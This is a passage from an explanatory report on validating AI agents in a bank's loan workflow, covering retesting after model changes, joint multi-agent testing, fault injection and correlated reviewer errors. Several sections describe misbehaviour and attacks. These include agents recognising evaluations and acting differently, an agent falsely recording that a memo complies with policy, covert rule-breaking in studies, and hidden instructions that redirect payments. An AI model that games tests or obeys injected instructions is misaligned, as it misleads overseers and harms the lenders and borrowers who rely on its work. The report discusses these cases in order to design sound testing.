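Pooling could help a great deal with agents. Ten banks that use vendor B's review agent could share the cost of 3,000 runs, though each would still have to test its own policy summary and permissions. The new definition of higher risk fits agents less well because it depends on what could happen if a relationship is "disrupted", such as a violation of law or material harm to the bank's finances. An agent that stops working clearly counts as a disruption, but one that keeps running and approves bad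 loans may not.

Dropping the lists could also weaken banks in negotiations, since they could no longer point to a supervisor's list when asking vendors for documents. When the regulators proposed closer oversight of core providers, the firms that run banks' main account systems, they complained that these firms sometimes give banks little transparency (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*).

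### What developers publish about foundation models

The bank can get some information about vendor C's model without vendor B's help. When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card describing their own tests of its abilities, safety and behaviour. A system card might report how often the model followed instructions hidden in its input, but it will not report how often the model approves a faulty loan memo. The developer will also have tested the model with different prompts and tools from vendor B's.

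Some developers go further. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out detailed arguments about whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, and the limitations of those arguments. Three staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed the part on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently.

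The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that Anthropic later announced for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A bank that had read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

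Wider access did not make much more evidence public. METR's evaluators saw extensive internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addressed a different question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose its main conclusions and whether they depended on redacted material.

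A bank has far less influence over a developer than METR has, and fewer specialists to interpret what it receives, but it also needs less information. It should ask for version numbers, the dates of updates and the results of tests on the bank's own files. Vendor C has good commercial reasons to hide its training methods, but much weaker reasons to hide these details.

### Why a new foundation model means a new validation

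Suppose vendor B replaces vendor C's model with a cheaper one without changing its own software. The bank should treat this as a material change and validate the agent again, because the foundation model evaluates the memo. The bank's staff may regard it as a technical update because the screens and the agent's permissions stay the same.

Replacing the model could change how often the agent cheats, for example by recording that a memo complies with the policy without opening the policy. Suppose the old model does this in 1% of runs and the new one in 8%. At 400 loans a month, the number of memos not checked against the policy would rise from 4 to 32.

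A change this large would show up quickly, since at a rate of 8%, 50 runs have about a 98% chance of including at least one case. Ruling out a rare failure takes a full set of new runs, because the 3/n bound applies only to the model the bank tested.

### Agents that recognise a test

All the methods so far assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. But an agent may detect signs of a test, such as an invented company name or a payment system that never responds, and act differently. This problem doesn't arise with a scoring model, because a borrower's accounts stay the same when a validator examines the model.

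*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, with 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both found it easier to recognise tests in which a model acted as an agent than tests in the form of a chat, which is a problem for validators of agents.

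*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being tested. The study included causal evidence that this awareness affected their behaviour.

The problem remained in 2026. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic disagreed after the Mythos 5 incident about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. A bank has the same difficulty when vendor B's latest version passes more tests, and the explanation determines whether the bank should trust the agent more or less.

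A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose the agent recognises a share $r$ of the test runs and never fails in those. Only the remaining $n(1-r)$ runs are informative, so the bound becomes

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-r)}.$$

If the agent recognises 90% of tests ($r$ = 90%), 3,000 clean runs put an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate in real use, instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the runs set no limit on that rate, and more runs of the same kind do not help. The bank can't simply correct for this recognition because it doesn't know $r$.

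An agent that believes it is being tested could also behave worse than it would in real use, because it might do things it would avoid if it thought they had real effects. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, an evaluation partner told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The bank must therefore cut its test system off from real payments and customers, and check for itself that the separation works.

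### Testing under real conditions

The best response is probably to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Shadow running does this by giving the agent real applications as they arrive, without letting its decisions take effect. Loan officers decide as before, and validators compare their decisions with the agent's. At 400 loans a month, two months would give 800 files and, if no failure occurred, an upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take seven and a half months without a failure.

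Shadow running shows validators only the first round of review, because the credit memo agent doesn't actually rewrite the memos that the review agent returns. If the system confirms an approval but the file then shows no loan, the review agent may infer that its decisions don't count. Loan officers will sometimes be wrong, so an independent reviewer should examine each disagreement between them and the agent instead of treating the officers' decision as correct.

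The bank can also plant invented applications in live traffic. Validators know the correct decision for each one, and a separate control prevents any money from being paid out. The invented firms need believable tax returns and bank statements, and the bank has to keep them out of its accounts and its reports to credit bureaus. To test whether the agent can spot the invented files, validators could give its foundation model a mixture of real and invented ones and ask it to tell them apart. If it does well, the files need more work. If it does poorly, that is only mildly reassuring, because a model may not reveal everything it has detected.

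A limited launch provides evidence unavailable from any test. Suppose shadow running indicates a failure rate below 0.4%. The bank then lets the agent decide 5% of its loans, or 20 a month, with a limit of $10,000 each. A loan officer checks every decision the next day. At a 0.4% failure rate, the affected loans would total at most 20 × 0.004 × $10,000 = $800 a month on average. If the agent decided all 400 loans at $80,000 each, the total would be $128,000. However, small loans are simpler, so good results on $10,000 loans are only partial evidence of how the agent would perform on $80,000 loans.

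### Contract terms that keep a validation valid

This validation applies to one configuration, and the vendors can change it. In *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late*, the veteran risk manager Jeannie Pumphrey calls contract terms and exit plans crucial safeguards. For the review agent, the most useful term is version pinning, a promise by vendor B to keep using one named version of vendor C's model until the bank agrees to a change. The promise should also cover vendor B's own prompts and software. Vendor B can keep it only if vendor C continues to offer that version, so vendor B needs a matching promise in its contract with vendor C.

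The bank cannot pin a version forever, because developers retire old versions and an old version may have weaknesses that attackers have learned to exploit. The bank therefore also needs notice of changes and access to the new version before the old one disappears. If each run takes five minutes and the bank can do 20 at once, 3,000 runs take 12.5 hours. Reading 150 trajectories at 20 minutes each takes another 50 hours of staff time, and any failure requires talking to vendor B and testing again. Thirty days' notice would be enough for tests on old files, but not for another two months of shadow running. The bank will also need its own way to detect unannounced changes.

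A small bank may not get these terms. It could keep the agent but have a loan officer approve each loan, or buy from a vendor that accepts the terms. Under SR 11-7, a bank that could not complete a validation was supposed to document the gap, tell senior managers and add other controls, and this remains good advice for agents. The bank's approval of the agent should list the versions, the policy summary and the types of file that validators tested. It should lapse when any of these changes, so that a clean result on 3,000 old files does not authorize a version that vendor B installs later.

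## Testing the agents together

The bakery's bank now has five validation reports, one for each agent, and all five recommend approval. The bank still has to decide whether to approve the loan workflow. If approving each agent supports approving the whole workflow, most of the testing is done. Otherwise, validators need a second set of tests in which the agents work together.

### What five good results imply

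Suppose each agent handles 98% of files correctly. If the errors are independent and no agent corrects another's, the share of files without an error is

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.904.$$

At 400 loans a month, about 38 would contain at least one error, compared with eight for any one agent.

Whether or not the agents' errors are independent, the workflow will get between 90% and 98% of files right, as long as each agent does as well in the workflow as it did in its test and nobody corrects anything. It would get 98% right if all five agents failed on the same difficult files, and 90% if no two ever failed on the same file. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a related limit for agents with independent errors: a team of $n$ cannot fail more than $n$ times as often as one agent. With independent errors, the five loan agents would come close to that limit, failing on 9.6% of files,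 or 4.8 times the 2% rate of a single agent.

The workflow can still do worse than 90%, because validators measured the 98% on files they had prepared, while in use each agent receives the previous agent's output. If the document reader adds accurate but confusing remarks that raise the credit memo agent's error rate from 2% to 10%, the workflow gets only 0.98⁴ × 0.90, or 83%, of files right. One error can also lead to others. If the credit memo agent keeps notes on past cases, it can record one misreading of a tax form as a rule and then repeat the mistake on every later file with that form.

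Later agents can also correct errors, which is the review agent's job. The first three agents leave an error in about 5.9% of files. If the review agent catches 92% of these, as it did with planted errors in the earlier example, about 0.5% remain. With a 2% error rate for payments, the workflow then gets 97.5% of files right. But the credit memo and review agents share vendor C's foundation model, so they may overlook the same things. If the review agent caught only half of the real errors, the workflow would get 95% right, and faulty loans would double from about 10 a month to 20. Neither agent's own validation can show which figure is correct, because the validators planted errors they chose themselves rather than errors the credit memo agent makes.

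### When evidence about the parts is enough

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, set out a method for working from the parts to the whole. A tester measures how often each agent fails on each kind of input, writes down how those failures combine, and weights the results by the mix of inputs the system will receive. They applied the method to three agents that answer the same question and vote. If $\Phi$ is the probability that at least two of the three fail, and $v$ is the probability that the voting software fails, the system fails with probability

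$$v + (1-v)\,\Phi.$$

Suppose the bank ran three document readers, each wrong on 2% of files, and used the majority's figure. If the readers' errors were independent and the voting software never failed, the majority's figure would be wrong on about 0.12% of files. If a quarter of each reader's errors came from a shared cause, such as badly scanned forms, it would be wrong on about 0.57%, nearly five times as many. And if the voting software itself failed on 1% of files, adding readers could not bring the failure rate below 1%.

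In the experiment, agents built on models from three vendors read official web pages on nine chemicals and extracted the hazard codes, ten times for each chemical. Over 267 usable runs, one agent never failed, another failed 7 times and the weakest failed 30 times. The vote kept 36 of these 37 failures out of the final answer, but using the best agent alone would have produced no failures. The vote failed once, when a call to one model did not go through. The other two agents then had to agree, and one of them omitted a code. Tunctürk and colleagues had not included this fallback to two agents in their description of how failures combine.

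The failure rate calculated for the vote from the separate results was between 3.6% and 6.2%, while the vote's own results gave 1.2% to 5.0%. The overlap is encouraging, but both ranges came from the same runs, and nine chemicals are too few to settle much. The bakery's document reader does a similar task to extracting facts from documents, so a bank could reasonably try the method on it.

Separate test results are therefore enough only under fairly strict conditions. Validators must know how one agent's failure affects the others, and must have tested each agent on what the others actually send it. They must allow for shared causes of failure, and test the links and fallbacks as well as the agents. They must also check the right property in each part, and this last condition is the main difficulty with an argument from Santander's AI lab.

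### Local checks and collective results

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues support their claim about local controls with a short proof by example. It has two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has thin files, meaning short credit records, so estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Leaving out random noise, each component calculates

$$\text{cautious score} = \text{estimate} - \lambda s,$$

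where $s$ is the uncertainty of the estimate and $\lambda$ is how heavily the component penalises uncertainty. Suppose two bakeries both have an estimate of 0.60, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. An established bakery with $s$ = 0.30 scores 0.51, and a new one with $s$ = 0.65 scores 0.405. If the cut-off is 0.45, only the established bakery gets a loan. The local check asks whether applicants with the same cautious score receive the same decision. They always do, so every component passes, yet the bank approves fewer applicants with thin files than equally sound applicants with long records.

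The proof is correct, but it is not really about interaction, because a single scoring model with this penalty would pass the same check and produce the same gap. Validators could find the gap by comparing the two groups' approval rates, without running any agents together. The check missed the gap because it measured consistency instead of approval rates, which the rule concerned.

A stronger example would measure the same property in the parts and in the whole. Suppose the bank allows a gap of up to five percentage points between the pass rates of new and established firms. An application goes through three screening steps, and each step passes 95% of established firms and 91% of new ones. The gap at each step is four points, which is within the limit. But 85.7% of established firms get through all three steps, against 75.4% of new firms, a gap of more than ten points. Separate tests can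 predict even this result, as long as each step's pass rates stay the same for the firms that reach it.

The Santander paper also includes a simulation with 200 credit components and the same two groups. Over 400 steps, the components increasingly penalise uncertainty in response to a shared signal about loan losses. The gap in approval rates grows from 0.05 to 0.41 without any violation of the local check. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues then add containment software that monitors the gap. When the gap exceeds 0.05, the software reduces the authority of a tenth of the components and applies a correction proportional to the excess. This holds the gap at 0.052.

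These figures depend on how the simulation works. Its components are formulas, not language models, and the settings make them more cautious at nearly every step, so the gap was bound to grow. A single component with the same settings would drift too. The containment rule also measures the gap directly, without delay or mistakes about who belongs to which group. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call this rule idealised and offer the simulation only as an illustration of a mechanism.

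Their list of six failure types is more useful to a tester because it suggests what to look for. The table applies the list to the loan workflow.

| Type of failure | Example in the loan workflow | What a joint test should record |
|---|---|---|
| Collective outcome | Several small gaps add up to a large one | Approval rates by group at the end |
| Strategic interaction | The credit memo agent finds wording that the review agent rarely questions | Quality of approved loans after repeated rounds |
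| Shared environment | News of rising defaults makes two agents cautious at once, so the bank refuses sound firms | Refusals before and after the news |
| Information passing between agents | A competitor's revenue reaches the bakery's owner | Other customers' data in outgoing messages |
| Combined permissions | A thief's email changes the account that the payment agent uses | Every route from an outside message to a payment |
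| Accountability | Nobody can explain why an owner's deposit counted as revenue | Whether the logs lead to a responsible person |

Researchers at a Visa lab have run the kind of test needed for the Santander argument, using the same measure for individual models and whole teams. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 teams of three from ten models by five developers. Twelve teams judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted which customers of a German bank would default. Team members read one another's answers and debated for up to five rounds. The next table shows three of the income teams. Bias is the difference in accuracy between men and women, and the two joint figures come from two forms of debate.

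| Team | Bias of each model alone | Bias of the team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

Across all the credit teams, this measure of bias fell by a median of about 8% compared with the models alone. But in one comparison in twenty, it rose by 45% or more. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a team's bias from the bias of its members.

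The individual examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The income tests used 488 people, roughly a third of them women, so different answers about four women could account for the rise from 0.109 to 0.133. Percentage changes also become very large when the original bias is close to zero. In addition, the models in the experiment debated a single question, whereas the loan agents divide the work among themselves. The experiment gives a bank good reason to measure the bias of its own workflow, but very little basis for predicting the result.

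### How errors travel between agents

To design joint tests, validators also need some idea of where failures start. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents and sorted the failures into 14 types. About 44% came from the design of the system, such as unclear roles or missing limits, 32% from misunderstandings between agents, and 24% from inadequate checking of results. Validators could find many of the design faults by reading the prompts and role descriptions before running anything. Testing each agent separately would miss the misunderstandings between them.

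The systems in the study failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, but these were mostly coding, mathematics and general tasks run with older models, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a bank's agents would fail today. The 14 failure types make a reasonable checklist, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can infer from a system's design which of them are most likely. In tests with *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams of agents, faulty runs often finished without any error signal, and AI models that judged the same failed run sometimes disagreed about its cause. People therefore have to read a sample of complete runs, including some that appear to have succeeded.

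How agents are arranged has a large effect on their results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving each of the 260 configurations the same computing budget. On financial analysis, single agents succeeded 35% of the time and teams with a coordinator 63%. On planning tasks, in which each step depends on the one before, single agents succeeded 57% of the time and teams whose members worked separately only 17%. The financial tasks suited teams because agents could research filings, news and operations at the same time. A bank should not assume that the loan workflow would benefit in the same way, because its steps follow one another.

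Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%.

Kim and colleagues found that teams whose members checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, and 31.4% fewer in finance, where figures are easier to verify. Both reductions are far below the 92% of errors that the reviewer catches in the earlier example, though the measures are not quite the same. If the review agent removed only 31% of errors, the workflow would get about 94% of files right. Coordinators were particularly good at preventing omissions, which fell to 8.3% from between 15.8% and 25.2%, an encouraging result given the risk of lost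 remarks. However, most of the teams used a single vendor's models, and the researchers tested each configuration on 20 to 100 tasks, too few to measure rare failures.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the case of the lost remark, reported in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They deliberately damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, for example by delaying them, dropping them or removing part of the content. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning, but the share was 76.2% when the fault was missing content. A message that lacks the remark about the $90,000 deposit still looks normal, so the next agent has no reason to stop.

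Under these faults, teams with a flat layout still completed 53.0% of tasks, while sequential and hierarchical teams completed about 3%. Nearly all of the advantage arose when one agent passed evidence to the agent that checks it or decides. The flat teams did better mainly when the receiving agent could get the same information another way. Changing the layout made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for changing the model. After a bad joint test, a bank may therefore gain more from changing the layout than from asking vendor B for a better model.

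Zhou and colleagues caused the faults on purpose, so 3% is not a normal success rate for a sequential workflow. The loan workflow is mostly sequential, though its shared file could provide the second route. Validators can easily test this by removing the remark from the memo agent's input and checking whether the review agent looks at the document reader's original output.

### Agents with different owners

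The bakery's accounting agent works for the bakery, so its responses to the bank's agents may not suit the bank, and sometimes may not suit the bakery's owner either. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study agents on opposite sides of a deal. Up to 100 customer agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the agents of up to 300 businesses, and paid the business they chose. Each customer agent was told to meet all of its customer's needs at the lowest price.

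The customer agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. This gave businesses that responded quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with one model and by 65% with another. Instructions hidden in a business's description could make some models send all their payments to that business, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune.

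Suppose the bakery's agent applies to four banks and accepts the first offer. A bank that takes a day to examine the file would lose the loan to one that answers in a minute, even if the slower bank offered a lower interest rate. The small-business unit might then ask for fewer checks. Testing only the bank's own five agents would not reveal this pressure, because it comes from agents outside the bank.

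The size of the first-offer advantage may be different for loans. The simulated market used invented customers and businesses, and the agents did not learn from earlier deals. Borrowing $80,000 is also a more serious decision than ordering dinner, and an owner would probably want to see the terms. But the wide differences between models still matter for testing, because the bank can't choose which model its applicants use.

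### A procedure for joint tests

PwC's *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025) recommends validating each agent and then testing the assembled system, which gets its own model ID and version in the inventory. PwC sells this kind of consulting work, but the advice fits the evidence. For the loan workflow, validators would start with the configuration the bank intends to use, then add any that could arise when something goes wrong, such as staff entering figures by hand while the document reader is down. The only failed vote in the chemicals experiment occurred in a fallback of this kind.

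Validators then inject faults at each of the seven permitted links. The table gives six kinds.

| Fault | Example | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The extracted figures never reach the credit memo agent | It waits, then refers the file to a loan officer |
| Late | A corrected figure arrives after approval | The workflow holds the payment |
| Duplicate | The payment agent receives the same approval twice | It pays once |
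| Partial | The remark about the deposit is missing | The review agent finds it in the original output |
| Out of date | The figures come from last year's tax return | An agent notices the date and asks for the new return |
| Altered | Revenue of $41,000 becomes $410,000 | The review agent compares it with the bank statements |

With 50 files for each fault at each link, this takes 7 × 6 × 50 = 2,100 runs. If the workflow mishandles a fault at least one time in ten, testing 50 files has a better than 99% chance of revealing it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can do some of this work. It can suppress a message, make a tool time out or interrupt a call to the foundation model, and it marks each injected fault in the record of the run so testers can tell it from natural faults. Validators would probably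 have to write the partial and altered messages themselves, since these depend on what a loan file means.

Injecting a fault shows how the workflow responds to it, but not how often it occurs. Validators can estimate the frequency from shadow-running logs. Suppose 1% of files contain an incomplete message, and the workflow made a bad payment in 60% of the tests with such messages. At 400 files a month, the bank should expect about 400 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 2.4 bad payments a month from this fault alone.

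To represent applicants, validators can build several accounting agents on different foundation models. One might be honest and competent, another might send the wrong year's documents, and a third might insist that a loan officer has already approved the loan. Skilled testers should use some of these agents to attack the bank's agents. The bank should also run many applications at once to check whether information leaks from one file to another. Because the bank will never know exactly which agents its customers use, validators should update these test agents using real correspondence.

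The most important results come at the end of the workflow: the amount paid, the account it went to, whether the loan was within policy, and whether another customer's data left the bank. Validators should also count how often a file goes back to an earlier agent. Measuring gaps in approval rates between groups requires large samples. If the bank approves about 70% of applications, validators need roughly 650 files from each group to measure the gap to within five percentage points either way.

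Loan officers should process the same files as the team, and so should a single agent that does all the work before payment. Tunctürk and colleagues advise comparing a team with the best single agent instead of the average one. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. If one agent prepares and checks loans as well as three do, the bank can remove several links between agents, along with their tests. It should still keep payment separate, for the same reason banks don't let one employee both approve a loan and send the money.

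When something changes, the bank should repeat some or all of the tests, depending on the change. After an update from vendor C, it should repeat them all. If the bank only rewords its memo template, validators could start by testing the links into and out of the credit memo agent and running a few hundred ordinary files. If the mortgage department wants to use the same document reader, PwC would have the bank assess the new use separately. The reader's approval for bakeries' tax returns is weak evidence that it can read mortgage applicants' payslips accurately.

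### What joint tests cost

With three live versions of each agent, the workflow has 243 configurations. Giving each one the 3,000 clean runs that support a failure rate below 0.1% takes

$$243 \times 3{,}000 = 729{,}000 \text{ runs}.$$

If each agent needs five minutes per file, one joint run takes 25 minutes. With 20 runs going at once, the whole programme would take 633 days, and the vendors would have replaced most of the versions before it ended. Reading 150 complete runs for each configuration, at 20 minutes per run, would take one person about seven years. For comparison, PwC says validating a risk model usually takes one to three months.

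Software testers often reduce such numbers with pairwise coverage, choosing configurations so that every version of each agent appears at least once with every version of every other agent. The loan workflow has 90 such pairs, and 11 well-chosen configurations cover them all, which reduces the total to 33,000 runs. Validators could instead divide 3,000 runs among the 11 configurations, but the 0.1% limit would then apply only to their average, and the limit for each configuration alone would be about 1.1%.

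Pairwise coverage can miss faults that appear only when three particular versions run together. The lost remark could be one of these faults, because three agents each played a part in it. There are 270 ways to choose three agents and a version of each, and 11 configurations can cover at most 110 of them.

An interface contract is a fixed specification of what one agent may send another, enforced by ordinary software. For example, the document reader would have to send revenue as a number, the tax year as a date and any doubts in a field that the memo must reproduce. A new version of the reader would then need its own validation and proof that it meets the contract, but not a test with every version of every other agent. Validating fifteen agent versions at 3,000 runs each would take 45,000 single-agent runs, plus 3,000 joint runs to check the contracts themselves.

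The software can reject a message with no tax year, but it can't detect that the reader took the wrong year's figure or wrongly left the doubts field empty. Faults like these often passed without warning in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. A contract also doesn't address a weakness in vendor C's model.

Removing links reduces the number of faults to inject. If the review agent sent doubtful files to a loan officer and nothing could go back to an earlier agent, the workflow would have four links instead of seven, and the fault tests would need 1,200 runs instead of 2,100. But removing links can also remove the second route to information that helped the flat teams. A sensible compromise is to give the review agent read-only access to the document reader's original output. This adds one more link to test, but it is probably worth it for this workflow.

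The easiest way to avoid most of the 729,000 runs is to prevent most of the configurations from occurring. The bank can release the five agents together as a numbered set and use the same set to process a file from start to finish. If three versions of the set are live, there are then only three configurations to test.

| Approach | Runs | Time at 20 runs at once | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
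| Every configuration | 729,000 | 633 days | Versions released in the meantime |
| Pairwise coverage | 33,000 | 29 days | Faults that need three or more particular versions |
| Interface contracts | 45,000 single and 3,000 joint | 10 days | Wrong or missing content in a valid message |
| Three complete sets | 9,000 | 8 days | Any mixture of the sets |

Complete sets with interface contracts between the agents seem the best choice for a bank that makes 400 small loans a month. The bank will probably need to test only one new set at a time, which takes about 63 hours of computing plus the fault tests and the reading. This approach depends on version pinning. If vendor C updates its model overnight, the bank is running a set that nobody has tested, and it should send new applications to loan officers until that set has passed.

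## Keeping effective challenge independent

After the tests, somebody has to judge the results and be willing to refuse approval. The small-business unit will want approval, because a refusal would send 400 applications a month back to loan officers. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance listed incentives, competence and influence as the three conditions for effective challenge. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC kept competence and influence but replaced incentives with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity".

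The review agent checks every memo, but it can't provide this challenge. The small-business unit runs it as part of the workflow, and it judges individual loans rather than the system that makes them. Whoever challenges the workflow also has to challenge the review agent.

### The skills a challenger needs

Validating the scoring model requires statistics and some knowledge of lending. Validating the loan workflow also requires people who can follow a trajectory, know how attackers hide instructions in documents, and can tell when a memo misreads a bakery's accounts. Hardly anyone can do all of this, so the bank needs a team whose members look at the same files. Otherwise, a security specialist might see the remark about the $90,000 deposit disappear between two agents and not realize it matters, while a credit officer who would realize it might never open the log.

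Nagaraj and Lee treat the ability to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its rules, as part of competence. In their analysis, the most worrying attack is the most cost-effective one, typically a moderate campaign that exploits several weaknesses together. A team that spends a month on one elaborate attack could miss a theft that requires only an email and a badly assigned permission.

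The bank can test the team before relying on it. For example, someone outside the team could plant ten faults in a copy of the workflow. If the team finds only three, a clean report from it on the real workflow is weak evidence that the workflow is sound. SR 26-2 allows a bank to use outside specialists as long as it oversees their work, and using them may be the quickest way to get people who understand attacks on agents.

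### Who answers for the joint outcome

The lost remark also shows why the incentive condition is hard to meet. Each agent did its own task correctly, so each owner can blame another part of the workflow and has little reason to look for the fault.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call this a responsibility gap, an outcome for which no single agent, and often no single person, is answerable. They cite a proof that checking a sequential group decision process for such gaps is, in general, computationally intractable. They propose assigning each kind of joint outcome to a named role in advance instead of searching for every gap. With five agents, the bank can do this by hand. It lists the outcomes it fears most, such as a loan made against the owner's own money, and asks each owner which ones they would have to explain. Any outcome that nobody claims goes to the executive who owns the workflow.

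That executive should not also decide whether the challenge was good enough. Vendor B has a conflict of interest too, because it supplies both the document reader and the review agent. If validators complain that the review agent accepts the extracted figures with too little checking, they are asking vendor B to find fault with two of its own products.

The people who configure an AI reviewer may have bonuses to protect, even though the reviewer does not. If returned memos slow lending and the small-business unit controls the reviewer's prompt, staff could soften the prompt one reasonable-looking edit at a time until the reviewer returns few memos. Validators should therefore control the prompt of any AI reviewer they rely on. Similarly, a validator who designs a fix, such as a new field for doubts in the memo template, should leave testing it to a colleague.

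SR 26-2 gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewers' place in the organisation chart. A small bank could therefore use its fraud manager as the challenger, provided that person understands the workflow and gains nothing from its launch.

### Whether a bank can make a vendor change anything

SR 26-2 describes challengers with enough influence "to effect any change", but nobody at the bakery's bank has that much influence over vendor C's foundation model. The bank buys the model directly for its credit memo agent but gets it through other vendors for the intake and review agents.

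Suppose validators show that the review agent overlooks owners' deposits because vendor C's model tends to treat every deposit as revenue. The bank can correct its own policy summary the same day. Vendor B might change its prompt within weeks, especially if other banks complain. Vendor C may do nothing until it releases its next model, which could have a different weakness.

The validators do have influence over how the bank uses the agents. They can ask for ordinary software that flags any deposit from an account in the owner's name, lower the $100,000 limit, or refuse to approve the workflow. Nagaraj and Lee define influence as the authority to block deployment, and a bank can give its validators that authority without asking any vendor.

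The authority to refuse the agents means little if the bank cannot manage without them. Once the bank has moved its loan officers to other jobs, a refusal would stop small-business lending, and senior managers would be tempted to overrule it. A bank that wants independent challenge therefore has to keep paying for a manual process as a backup.

### Why banks turn to AI reviewers

One person spending 20 minutes per run would need 1,000 hours, or about seven months, to read the 3,000 joint runs for a new set of agents. The 2,100 fault tests would add 700 hours. Reading all 400 live loans each month is more manageable, at 133 hours, but a bank with fifty such workflows would need almost fifty full-time readers.

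The obvious answer is to have another AI system read everything and pass the suspicious runs to people. Whether this works depends on what the AI reviewer misses. If the agent that writes the memos makes an error in 5% of them and the reviewer misses 20% of those errors, the share of memos with an undetected error is

$$0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01.$$

If the drafting agent and the reviewer use the same foundation model and the reviewer therefore misses 60% of the errors, the proportion of memos that are faulty and get through is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. On 400 loans a month, that raises the number of faulty memos getting through from 4 to 12. The reviewer also returns fewer memos, which looks like an improvement to the bank.

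### How often different models make the same mistakes

Different foundation models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the natural remedy of using a different model for the reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions (against 33% by chance) and 42% of the time on another (against 13%). Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

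This 60% measures how often two wrong answers match. It is not a reviewer's miss rate, which also depends on how often the reviewer is wrong when the writer is.

Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key for grading the others. The judges scored less accurate models too high, especially models from the same provider. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself, so this can happen even without a preference for the provider's models. Judges also scored more accurate models too low, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers differed. A weak reviewer could therefore approve bad memos that share its mistakes and send back good ones.

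Later work supports this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These are older models, but newer ones may be no more independent if more accurate models make more similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and paying for each vendor's higher tier did not remove the correlation.

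How much does a different model help, then? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates accuracy from similarity. If one agent is wrong on a share $p_1$ of files, the other on a share $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong on a share

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose the credit memo agent and the review agent each judge whether a deposit counts as revenue, and the first is wrong on 5% of files and the second on 20%. If their errors are uncorrelated ($\rho$ = 0), both are wrong on 1% of files, and those errors get through. A fairly modest correlation of 0.23 triples that share to 3%.

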